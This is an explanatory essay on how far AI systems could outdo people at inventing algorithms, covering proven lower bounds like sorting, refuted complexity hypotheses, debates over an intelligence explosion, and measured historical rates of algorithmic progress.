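# How far AI could surpass people at inventing algorithms, and what limits the gap

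## What an advantage in inventing algorithms is and how to measure it

An algorithm is a procedure with definite steps for solving a problem, such as sorting a list of names, planning a delivery route or training a neural network. Two algorithms can produce the same answer but need vastly different amounts of computation. Algorithmic innovation means finding a procedure that solves a problem with less computation, or solves it better with the same computation. For most of the history of computing, people did all of this work. AI systems now do some of it, and researchers disagree about how far ahead of people they could get. The question is especially important because AI itself runs on algorithms, so a system that is better than people at inventing them could help build a better system.

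### Cost, bounds and headroom

Computer scientists usually count the elementary steps of an algorithm instead of timing it, since the same algorithm runs faster on a newer machine. The count grows with the size of the input, n. The simplest way to sort a list compares every entry with every other, which takes roughly n² comparisons. Merge sort repeatedly halves the list until single entries remain, then merges the pieces in order. The merging takes about log₂ n rounds of about n comparisons each, or about n log₂ n in total. Sorting 1,000 entries takes about 10,000 comparisons with merge sort and a million with the simple method. For a million entries, the counts are about 20 million and a trillion. At ten million comparisons a second, sorting the longer list would take two seconds with merge sort and 28 hours with the simple method.

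The exponent is the power of n at which the running time grows. It is 2 for the simple method and 1 for merge sort, ignoring the slowly growing logarithm. The algorithm with the lower exponent is always faster on large enough inputs, but it may be slower on small ones because each of its steps can carry more overhead.

The amount of computation the best known algorithm uses is an upper bound on how much the problem requires. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm of a stated kind can use less than a certain amount. For example, a list of n entries to be sorted can arrive in n! different orders (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). A comparison has two outcomes, so in the worst case it rules out no more than half of the orders still possible. Any method that sorts by comparing entries therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is about 18.5 million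 for a million entries.

The headroom for a problem is the distance between the best known algorithm and the best possible one. It is tiny for sorting by comparison, where no person or machine could invent a method that saves even a tenth of merge sort's comparisons on a long list. Sorting is unusual, though. For many problems, the best lower bound anyone has proved is far below the running time of the best known algorithm, and sometimes it is little more than the time needed to read the input. The true headroom for these problems could be anything from zero to that whole difference.

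Tasks outside computer science also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. AI Impacts (2022), a project that studies the prospects of advanced AI, points out that people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, whereas Go can be played much better than people play it. Even when people do a task perfectly, a machine could do it faster or more cheaply. Similarly, a system that invents algorithms no better than people's has an advantage if it finds them faster.

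### Where the dispute came from

The expectation that thinking machines would soon outstrip their makers is about as old as the computer. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) finds it in Alan Turing's writing of 1951, and finds a specific mechanism for it in the work of the statistician I. J. Good, who described what he later named the "intelligence explosion" in 1959. The best-known version is in Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever (passage reproduced on organism.earth). Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

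Good compared his machine with one person, but computers and their software are the work of a great many people, and much of the later argument depends on that difference. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". The posts fill most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that keeps its best tools to itself, uses them to make better tools, and emerges only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had understood early that computer tools could help improve computer tools, but he lost most of his funding in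 the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate in a big community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought what mattered most was how fast a competitor could use its output to improve itself further, and that this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. He and Hanson agreed on much of what makes one competitor pull away from the rest. Results vary more when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less when rivals can see and copy each other's work. Both conditions matter for algorithms, because an algorithm sometimes rests on a single idea and anyone can copy it after publication.

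Hanson expected AI to begin with uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* names Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who revisited some of Hanson's arguments in 2018, as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side of the debate.

### Better than whom?

The claim that AI is better than people at inventing algorithms can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

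The easiest comparison to run is with a single top expert. AtCoder, a Japanese organiser of programming contests, pitted an OpenAI system against its human finalists in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly won a ten-hour open-ended optimisation task, with the OpenAI system second, as heise online reported in *AI loses in coding duel*. At the 2026 finals an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the Algorithm Division and beat every human finalist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. Contestants in that division look for efficient exact solutions, which the problem setters normally already have. A perfect score therefore shows speed and reliability at finding solutions that others have already found, but does not lower any upper bound.

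The standard is far higher when AI is compared with a whole research field. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, reserves the word superintelligence for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. That is several hundred thousand person-years of work per problem. The best known algorithm for a problem is a natural stand-in for the field, since it reflects what the field has achieved so far. But fields spread their effort unevenly, so beating the best known algorithm means much more on a famous problem, where the record may represent decades of competition, than on an obscure one, where it may be just what a single author needed for a lemma.

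AI tools make it harder to define the human standard. Genewein and colleagues note that this standard keeps moving because better technology makes people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it. They therefore allow their hypothetical experts only the technology of 2010. They also consider, but set aside, a stricter test in which the system alone must perform virtually as well as the system working with a large group of people. The stricter test is the relevant one for deciding whether to keep human researchers on a project. It also affects how to read the many published results in which people chose the problem and wrote the test for solutions, and a program did the searching. These results show what people and the program can do together, but not how much of the credit belongs to the program.

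### Four measures

The most direct measure is the gain factor: how many times less computation the new algorithm needs than the old one at a stated problem size. The size has to be part of the statement. Merge sort has a gain factor of 100 over the simple method at 1,000 entries and of 50,000 at a million. Training methods for AI can behave the same way. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, cites an experiment in which the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at one scale and 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger. (Computing power multiplied by such a gain factor is what AI researchers call effective compute.)

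Even at a fixed budget, there are two ways to measure a better algorithm's advantage. With a trillion comparisons, the simple method sorts a million entries, and merge sort could sort the same list with 50,000 times fewer comparisons. Merge sort could also use the full trillion to sort about 29 billion entries, and the simple method would need roughly 800 million times its budget to match that. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* warns that people often confuse these two quantities in discussions of AI. It adds that the estimated speed of progress in image recognition can change by a factor of ten depending on the target level of performance.

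A second measure is the lead in years: how long people without the machine would have needed to reach the same algorithm. Nobody can observe this directly. One can estimate it from the pace at which people were already improving. If they make the algorithms for a problem better by a steady fraction r each year, then

gain factor = (1 + r)^(lead in years),

and so the lead is log(gain factor) / log(1 + r). Everything depends on r, which varies enormously between fields. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found 5 to 15 per cent a year for programs that test whether a logical formula can be true, and about a doubling each year for some programs in mixed integer programming, a branch of optimisation. For AI training, Genewein and colleagues use a factor of three a year, and Epoch AI's newsletter offers a best guess of ten, with a range from two to fifty and a warning that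 much of the gain may come from better data.

| Yearly improvement by people | Lead from a 1% saving | Lead from a gain factor of 10 | Lead from a gain factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 days | 47 years | 142 years |
| 15% | 26 days | 16 years | 49 years |
| 100% (doubling) | 5 days | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 200% (threefold) | 3 days | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 900% (tenfold) | 1.6 days | 1 year | 3 years |

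The column for a 1 per cent saving matches a real case cited in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on a language model, made discoveries that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. In a field that improves threefold a year, people make that much progress in about three days. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* equates a much larger gain, a factor of 1,000 in training compute, with a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, which implies a rate of about fivefold a year. In a field that improves by 5 per cent a year, the same gain would take more than a century.

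Converting an AI's lead into years of human progress gives only a rough estimate, because progress on a single problem often stops for years and then jumps, and it must slow down as less room for improvement remains. A lead calculated from people's past average rate is too short if they were about to get stuck, and much too long if they were a month away from a breakthrough.

The cost of a discovery covers the whole attempt, including running the model, testing the candidates that failed, and the time of the people who prepared the problem. Published figures rarely include all of it. Sakana AI, whose agent came first in an AtCoder optimisation contest with 804 human participants, gives the cost as $1,300 of compute, which leaves out the development of the agent. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives a more expensive example, in which OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent on a test where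 the average paid online worker scored about 64. To do this, the model generated as much text as 5,700 copies of *War and Peace*, at a cost above most people's annual salary, so whether the result counts as superhuman depends on how much one is willing to pay.

The last measure is the share of problems on which a system beats the best known algorithm. To measure it, someone fixes a list of problems in advance and runs the system on all of them. Without such a list, people hear only about the successes. A system that gains a factor of 1,000 on one problem in a hundred and nothing on the other 99 will look impressive when announced, but may be worth less to its owner than one that saves a fifth of the computation on half of them. That depends on which problems each system improves, so the share is most useful alongside the gain factors and a rough idea of what each problem is worth.

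### Three answers on offer

Some researchers think the advantage could be enormous. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. Each improvement in the algorithms would make the inventing system more capable, and this gain would outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

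Others expect the advantage to have little practical effect. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues that the hardest remaining problems limit how much AI can change the economy, and that some necessary tasks may be ones nobody has thought to test. Genewein and colleagues mention a related view, that AI will be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. For algorithms, this would mean that AI sets many records but lets people do little that was impossible before.

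A middle position is that the advantage is large but limited by testing and computing power. New ways of training AI have to be tested by experiment, and a central issue in Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* is whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones. If the benefits of the important ones appear only in large training runs, the supply of computers limits how fast even a brilliant inventor can proceed. Genewein and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to build automatic evaluations of general ability that stay reliable once the systems being tested are better than people.

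## Proven limits on how good an algorithm can be

A lower bound applies even to algorithms that nobody has written yet, so it limits a superintelligent inventor as much as a student. Where the best known algorithm is already close to the bound, AI cannot outdo people by much, at least in the quantity that the bound limits. Sorting by comparison is the clearest example.

### The bound on sorting

Sorting n entries by comparing pairs takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, because each comparison can leave at least half of the remaining orders possible. Three names, for example, can arrive in six orders. The first comparison can leave at least three of those orders possible, and the second can leave at least two, so a third comparison is sometimes needed.

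The lower bound for sorting a million entries is about 18.49 million comparisons. Merge sort takes at most about 18.95 million, slightly fewer than the 20 million given by the formula n log₂ n. This is because merging two sorted lists with m entries in total takes at most m − 1 comparisons, since the last remaining entry needs none. Merge sort therefore exceeds the bound by 2.5 per cent, so no inventor could reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by more than a factor of 1.025.

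*Self-Improving Algorithms* (2009) proves that the average number of comparisons needed to sort a list is at least the entropy of its order, a measure in bits of how unpredictable that order is. When all orders are equally likely, the entropy is log₂(n!), so the limit on the average is the same as the limit on the worst case. If a program only ever receives lists in one of 1,024 equally likely orders, the entropy is 10 bits and the limit drops to an average of ten comparisons, however long the lists are.

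### What the bound leaves out

The theorem covers only methods that find the order by comparing entries. To sort a million exam marks between 0 and 100, a program can instead read the list once, count how often each mark occurs, and then write out the right number of 0s, 1s, 2s and so on. It never compares two marks, and its running time grows in proportion to n. Bucket sort and radix sort also use the structure of the values, and *Self-Improving Algorithms* names both as exceptions to its bound. An inventor who notices such structure in the data can beat merge sort by far more than 2.5 per cent.

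Merge sort also usually needs memory for a second copy of the list, and the comparison count puts no limit on how much of that memory a better method could save. People have worked less on reducing memory use than on increasing speed. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025), a survey, found no improvement in memory use for 80 per cent of algorithm problems. It suggests that the first algorithms may already have been economical, that further savings may be hard to find, or that researchers may have cared less about memory than about speed. If the last reason is common, an AI that worked on reducing memory use could find savings that people overlooked.

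Running time depends on more than comparisons, since a processor also uses instructions to move data. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented AlphaDev, a program that learned by trial and error to build sorting routines one machine instruction at a time. For lists of three entries it found a routine of 17 instructions where the existing one had 18. The new routine makes the same number of comparisons but uses one fewer instruction to move data. DeepMind reported speed-ups of up to 70 per cent on short lists and about 1.7 per cent on lists of more than 250,000 entries, and the routines were added to a standard library for the C++ programming language. AlphaDev improved on people's sorting code after half a century of work on sorting, but the theorem's limit on comparisons still holds.

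### How many problems have reached their limit

Many problems besides sorting already have algorithms that can be improved by at most a constant factor. In *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, a master's thesis at MIT, Liu (2021) compared the best known algorithm with the best proved lower bound for 113 algorithm families, each of which holds all the algorithms for one problem. The list of families came from *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* by Sherry and Thompson (2021), who drew it up from 57 textbooks. In 64 per cent of the families, the lower bound matched the best algorithm's running time, apart from constant factors. In another 15 per cent, the gap was smaller than a factor of n. Only four families had a gap between a polynomial lower bound (one that grows like a fixed power of n) and an exponential running time.

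The total mixes problems whose limits differ greatly in strength, so it doesn't show that an AI has little left to find in more than three-quarters of the textbook problems. The difference depends on two classes of problems, P and NP. P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, it is easy to check that a school timetable has no clashes, even if the timetable took a long time to find. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

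Liu counts NP-hard problems with exponential algorithms as having reached their limit. That is generous, because P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms for them. Exponential algorithms can still differ greatly in speed: at n = 100, one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about three trillion times as many as one that takes 1.5ⁿ. The word "optimal" is safest for the 50 families, 44 per cent of the list, whose algorithms run in polynomial time and match their lower bounds. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, including Thompson, 2026) puts the optimal share in this line of work at "around half".

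Of those 50 families, 32 reached their limit with an algorithm that takes time proportional to the size of the input. No algorithm can do better, because it has to read its input. Liu calls such a bound trivial, and the thesis lists only a trivial bound for more than half of the families. A trivial bound settles how fast an algorithm can be when an existing algorithm matches it. That question remains almost entirely open for factoring whole numbers, linear programming (finding the best plan under linear constraints) and matrix multiplication, the subject of the next section.

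The list also leans towards the problems people have worked on hardest, as Liu acknowledges, since an algorithm usually reaches a textbook only after much study. An inventor working on an engineering firm's less popular problems should expect more room for improvement than the survey suggests. The comparison also ignores constant factors, so a family can count as optimal even when its best program could run ten times faster.

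### Why strong lower bounds are rare

Improving an upper bound takes only one good algorithm, but proving a lower bound means ruling out every algorithm that would beat it, including those that use ideas nobody has had. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes lower bounds for general models of computation, without unproved assumptions, as "far beyond current techniques".

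*Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (Ko, 2026) shows how modest the proved limits can be. One of its problems is to keep track of a network while someone adds one-way links, and to answer at any time whether a route leads from one point to another. The theorem counts only memory reads and writes and ignores all other computation. It shows that either adding a link or answering a query must take a number of memory accesses that grows at least as fast as (log n / log log n)², where n is the number of points. For a million points, this is about 21 accesses, leaving constant factors aside. A method that Michael Fredman and Michael Saks introduced in 1989 gives about 5, for networks that can also lose links. Researchers suspect that the true number for many such problems grows as a power of n, which could mean hundreds or thousands of accesses for a million points (the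 square root of a million is 1,000).

Since proofs were so hard to find, researchers built a system of conditional limits. They picked a few problems that had resisted improvement for decades and assumed that the known algorithms were essentially the best possible. Then they proved, for many other problems, that a faster algorithm would also speed up one of the chosen few. The system had three main assumptions:

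- 3SUM asks whether three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the 3SUM hypothesis holds that the exponent 2 cannot fall.
- All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points of a network, and the APSP hypothesis holds that the exponent 3 cannot fall.
- The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns logical formulas with n true-or-false variables, and holds that no method of testing whether a formula can be true is much faster in general than trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

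In March 2026, *Universe Reduction for APSP* (2026) still introduced them as a small set of "believable core assumptions".

### The hypotheses that fell in October 2026

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the running-time exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and for APSP from 3 to 2.9995, which refutes the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended it, and Claude checked the main results in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs.

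The newly discovered algorithm computes selected entries of the product of two thin tables of numbers. Computing these one by one is slow because each entry combines a whole row of the first table with a whole column of the second, while the known fast method computes every entry, including those that aren't needed. The new algorithm starts from a fast method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out the operations used only for unneeded entries. For most fast methods this would save too little, but it works here because an algebraic identity in Coppersmith's method has a special pattern. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

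Researchers had shown that 3SUM and APSP could be turned into the table problem. Because they assumed 3SUM and APSP were hard, they took this as evidence that the table problem was hard too. When it proved easier than they thought, the same conversions gave faster algorithms for 3SUM and APSP.

By the measures of the previous section, this result is a long lead in years but a tiny gain factor. Decades of human research had reduced the 3SUM running time only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. But lowering the exponent by 0.0008 saves only about 1 per cent of the work on a list of a million numbers, even if the new method adds no overhead. Halving the work would take a list whose length is a 377-digit number. Later versions may do better. For now, the result shows that there was room for improvement, but gives little indication of how much.

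Algorithms for 3-SAT overturned the third assumption. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula made of clauses with three terms each can be true, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds that solving it takes exponential time. ETH is a weaker assumption than SETH, so if ETH is false, SETH is false too. OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that runs in slightly less than exponential time. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat the hypothesis as refuted. Ko, writing earlier, calls the results claims, though the Anthropic paper comes with a formal proof in Lean. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) has since refuted another assumption.

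Refuting the assumption behind a conditional limit removes the limit but does not make the problem easy. In Liu's list, only two families, maximum flow and sequence alignment, take their best bounds from SETH. Sequence alignment counts the single-letter edits needed to turn one string into another, and biologists use it to compare DNA. The argument that made its quadratic algorithm look optimal no longer holds, but the faster 3-SAT algorithm does not speed up sequence alignment, because the conversion only turns logical formulas into strings.

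Researchers are already re-deriving some of the lost limits from other assumptions. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) derives many geometric bounds from a different hypothesis, with almost unchanged proofs. Brunner and colleagues return to a weaker assumption from 1990, under which many results that relied on ETH still hold with slightly smaller exponents. These replacements deserve some caution, since experts' confidence in the assumptions they replace turned out to be a poor guide. The sorting bound is unaffected because it is proven, and the conjecture that P ≠ NP also still stands.

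### Do hard problems hold AI to human results?

Some writers have drawn a much broader conclusion from computational hardness, that AI can never get far ahead of people. The technologist Ramez Naam argues that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. As an analogy, he says that if designing intelligence is an n² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as its whole design team could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. He seems to reckon that twice the ability produces √2, or about 1.4, units of intelligence, which is 70 per cent of the AI's own 2. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, notes that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, and concludes that the people who work on them need not fear for their jobs.

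*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, quotes both men and fills in the missing steps in their argument. As he reconstructs it, most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so anyone can solve them only at small sizes. The best agent can then handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals, so it earns only slightly more and has little effect in the long run. Even all AIs together have little effect. Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from these premises but thinks most of them are false.

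The essay's first objection is that hardness results describe the worst case, and practical cases are often much easier. Programs that solve logical formulas handle planning problems with more than a million variables and over 100 million clauses, although the general problem is NP-hard. The objection is sound, and there are too many such examples to dismiss as luck, but they do not show that every practical case is easy. Li and colleagues report that solving a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time and an analysis made specially for that instance.

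Approximation is another way around hardness. By 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible one, which is as good as perfect for a route. But Branwen's conclusion is easier to defend for famous examples than for problems in general. Li and colleagues surveyed 118 important problems and found that approximation had brought significant speed-ups for only about a fifth of them. About a quarter of the problems that take exponential time to solve exactly have a polynomial-time approximation. Guarantees can also be weak. In the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain all of n items, a fast algorithm can guarantee an answer only within a factor of about ln n of the best one, or about 14 for a million items. A conditional lower bound rules out any fast algorithm that does much better. The survey probably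 understates how far approximation can go, because it leaves out methods that usually work well but come with no guarantee, and practitioners often use those.

Constant factors are the weakest of Branwen's objections. Two agents can face the same growth in cost while one runs thousands of times faster, thanks to better code, special chips or simply more computers. Branwen argues that this lets the faster agent handle inputs two or ten times as large, which is hardly a slight difference. Whether it does depends on the growth rate:

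| Cost of the algorithm | With 1,000 times more computation | With a million times more computation |
|---|---|---|
| n² | inputs 32 times larger | inputs 1,000 times larger |
| n³ | inputs 10 times larger | inputs 100 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | 10 more items | 20 more items |

The objection holds when the number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the problem. But Naam's side is right about problems that take 2ⁿ steps, where a million times more computing power raises the largest solvable n by only about 20. To solve much larger cases, an AI would have to find a better algorithm, exploit the structure of the actual cases, or accept an approximate answer.

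An AI could also change the problem, as people often do. A self-driving car with weaker vision than a person can carry laser sensors, and a warehouse owner can paint lines on the floor so that robots always know where they are. A limit on one problem therefore need not limit what an AI achieves, though some of the resulting advantage comes from money and control over the surroundings, not from a better algorithm.

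Branwen also argues that small edges can decide contests. The essay compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of about 2882 with a 2016 chess program rated 3358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. Small edges can also matter in business. A shipping company that removes the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its routes gains a lot if its profit margin is only a few per cent. Where rewards are proportional to performance, however, a small edge brings only a small gain, as when a hospital cuts its computing bill by 1 per cent.

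The essay's final objection is that AI systems need not be rare. Training a world-class Go player takes more than 15 years, whereas the owner of a Go program can copy it to another computer. Millions of systems that are no better than people at any single hard problem could therefore still change society a great deal. This objection also holds, but every copy faces the same proven limits. On a problem that requires 2ⁿ steps for n items, a million copies could handle only about 20 more items than one copy could in the same time.

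Complexity theory therefore cannot support Naam and Myhrvold's argument. Chess and Go are computationally hard in the sense Myhrvold means, yet machines are far better than people at both. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, explains that P ≠ NP would limit brains and computers alike, so it has no bearing on the difference between them. To outdo people, a machine needs only imperfect methods that are better than theirs. Branwen's reply rebuts this argument for a limit on AI, but it doesn't show how good AI would become. The essay also ranks the possibility that a widely believed conjecture is false as the least important way around hardness in practice. The 3SUM result, with its 1 per cent, has so far supported that ranking.

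### Factoring and human skills

In an online discussion of an interview by the mathematical physicist John Baez, two participants disagreed about how close today's algorithms are to the best possible. One suggested that thousands of hours of further work on factoring might produce only a difficult proof that today's best methods are about as good as possible. The other agreed that this would happen for some problems, but saw no reason to expect it for most problems, weighted by practical importance. He or she expected it least for skills at which people still far outperformed computers. The first replied that many practical problems, such as route planning and graph colouring, are NP-hard. Asked whether the brain's algorithms were close to optimal, the first participant said that many could probably be improved a great deal, but doubted that faster face recognition would help an AI improve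 itself.

Factoring is a weaker example than it looks. Liu lists only the trivial bound for it, so the belief that present methods are near the limit rests on people's failure to find better ones. That failure is still evidence, but weaker evidence since October 2026. For skills such as recognising faces or judging what someone else is thinking, there is no precise problem to prove a bound about. The doubter mentioned two signs that the brain falls short of the best possible: people can keep up only a limited number of relationships, and they make systematic errors of judgement. These suggest that better results are possible, but they don't show how much computation those results would take. Evolution had a very long time to improve the brain, but it was limited to slow nerve cells and a small supply of energy. A method that was nearly optimal under those conditions could be far from optimal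 on a computer.

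## How much algorithms have improved in the past

For many problems, nobody knows how close the best known algorithm is to the best possible one, so proven limits give little idea of how much an AI could still gain. The next best guide is how fast people have improved algorithms in the past. This speed also determines how much a lead in years matters, because being 20 years ahead gives an inventor almost no advantage in a field that barely improves. Researchers have measured the speed for many problems and found anything from no improvement to at least a doubling every year.

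### Six fields compared with hardware

Katja Grace wrote *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to gauge how quickly an AI might improve once intelligence was a matter of algorithms. It covers SAT solvers (programs that test whether a logical formula can be true), game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Grace found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from better hardware, and that most of the algorithmic gains came in small steps. She calls the report a collection of first glances. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats her estimate "with low confidence".

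The most detailed data come from the SAT competition, whose organisers publish how long each program took on each formula. Grace compared the contests of 2007, 2009 and 2011. For 189 formulas that appeared in two consecutive contests, the best time fell by an average of 35 per cent in two years, or 19 per cent a year. It fell by 13 per cent a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36 per cent a year from 2009 to 2011, and a change of computers in 2011 probably explains only part of the difference. Times fell most for formulas that had taken more than 100 seconds, by 24 per cent a year, compared with 9 per cent for those that had taken less than a second. A few formulas took two to ten times longer than before. Grace summarises SAT progress as 5 to 15 per cent a year, lower than several of the averages in her own tables.

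The evidence from the other fields is weaker. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but the computing power used to set the records grew ten-thousandfold, so Grace could not tell how much of the growth came from better algorithms. For simple models of magnets, faster computers made simulations 1,000 times faster between 1970 and 1995, and better algorithms made them a further ten million times faster. That figure comes from a report arguing for more large-scale simulation, and Grace suspects its authors picked cases with a lot of progress.

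### The textbook problems

Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid this problem by taking their cases from textbooks. They used 1,137 research papers to date each improvement in the 113 algorithm families that Liu later compared with lower bounds. An improvement counted only if it reduced the worst-case running time by more than a constant factor. The average family had 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm. For 110 families, they calculated how many times fewer operations the latest algorithm needs than the first at a given problem size, and converted this into a yearly rate.

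Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems. At the other extreme, 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year. The rest lie in between, and their rates depend heavily on the size of the problem:

| Problem size | Yearly improvement of the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
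| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

As with merge sort, the gain grows with the input. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the same improvements yield a 15-fold gain with 100 items and a gain of about 4 million-fold with 100 million. The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only on problems with more than about a trillion items, and few users have problems that large.

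The highest rates depend heavily on the starting point. The first algorithm in a family is often brute force, which tries every possibility and sometimes takes exponential time. Replacing it with a polynomial algorithm produces an enormous calculated gain, even if nobody ever used brute force on a large problem. Other choices understate progress. Sherry and Thompson leave out approximate methods and count a move from one exponential algorithm to another as no effective improvement, because larger problems remain out of reach either way. They also ignore constant factors, but this seems to matter little, since including them hardly changed the result in the 65 per cent of families for which the full number of steps could be reconstructed. Matrix multiplication is an important exception.

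The maximum subarray problem shows how uneven progress can be. The task is to find the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list of positive and negative numbers. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a method that took n³ steps for a list of n numbers. He and others soon reduced this to n² and then n log n, and in 1982 Kadane found a method that takes n steps. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillionfold reduction in five years. The growth rate cannot be reduced further, because any method has to read the whole list. Averaged over the years from 1977 to 2019, the improvement comes to 93 per cent a year, although all of it came in the first five years.

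Progress on the textbook problems has also slowed. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 per cent of the algorithm families already known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their limit, that the easier improvements had already been found, or that researchers had turned to approximation. The survey cannot show which of these mattered most.

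### Old and new programs on the same computer

Running old and new programs on the same computer shows how much of the progress came from software. Linear programming can find, for example, the cheapest mix of animal feed that meets a list of nutritional requirements. In mixed integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline sends. This requirement makes the problem NP-hard, but companies solve large cases every day with commercial programs called solvers.

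*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared solvers from 2000 to 2003 with solvers from 2017 to 2020, using the fastest result from each generation on each problem. On the same modern computer, the new generation was on average about 9 times faster at linear programming and about 50 times faster at mixed integer programming. The mixed integer speedup works out at 22 per cent a year, but part of it comes from parallel computing, because the new solvers could use up to eight processor cores. In separate tests, the modern computer ran old software about 20 times faster than a Pentium III did.

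These averages cover only the problems that both generations could solve within a day. A standard collection of 240 mixed integer problems included 149 that no old solver could finish in a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average to solve these. More computing power would have helped the old solvers little, since only 14 problems took them between two hours and a day. Koch and colleagues chose not to combine the solved and unsolved problems into one score because, with the same solvers and problems, they could get a "speed-up" of anything from 37 to 8,125 by changing the time limit and the penalty for running out of time.

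*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) describes a contest between old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware. One team had three SAT solvers from 1996 to 2003 and a computer from 2019, and the other had three solvers from 2016 and 2019 and a computer from 1999. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table gives the number of formulas that at least one of the three solvers in each group solved, and includes the two combinations that were not part of the contest.

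| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 87 | 124 |
| Solvers from 2016 and 2019 | 124 | 198 |

By this count, two decades of progress in software helped exactly as much as two decades of progress in hardware. Either one alone added 37 formulas, whereas the two together added 111, so they seem to reinforce each other. When Fichte and colleagues compared the solvers individually, new software did slightly better than new hardware, with an average of 94 formulas against 80. The benefit of the new computer varied by solver. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 formulas on the old computer and only 76 on the new one. The results might differ on another collection of formulas, because Fichte and colleagues chose ones that were within reach of the old solvers but still a challenge for the new ones.

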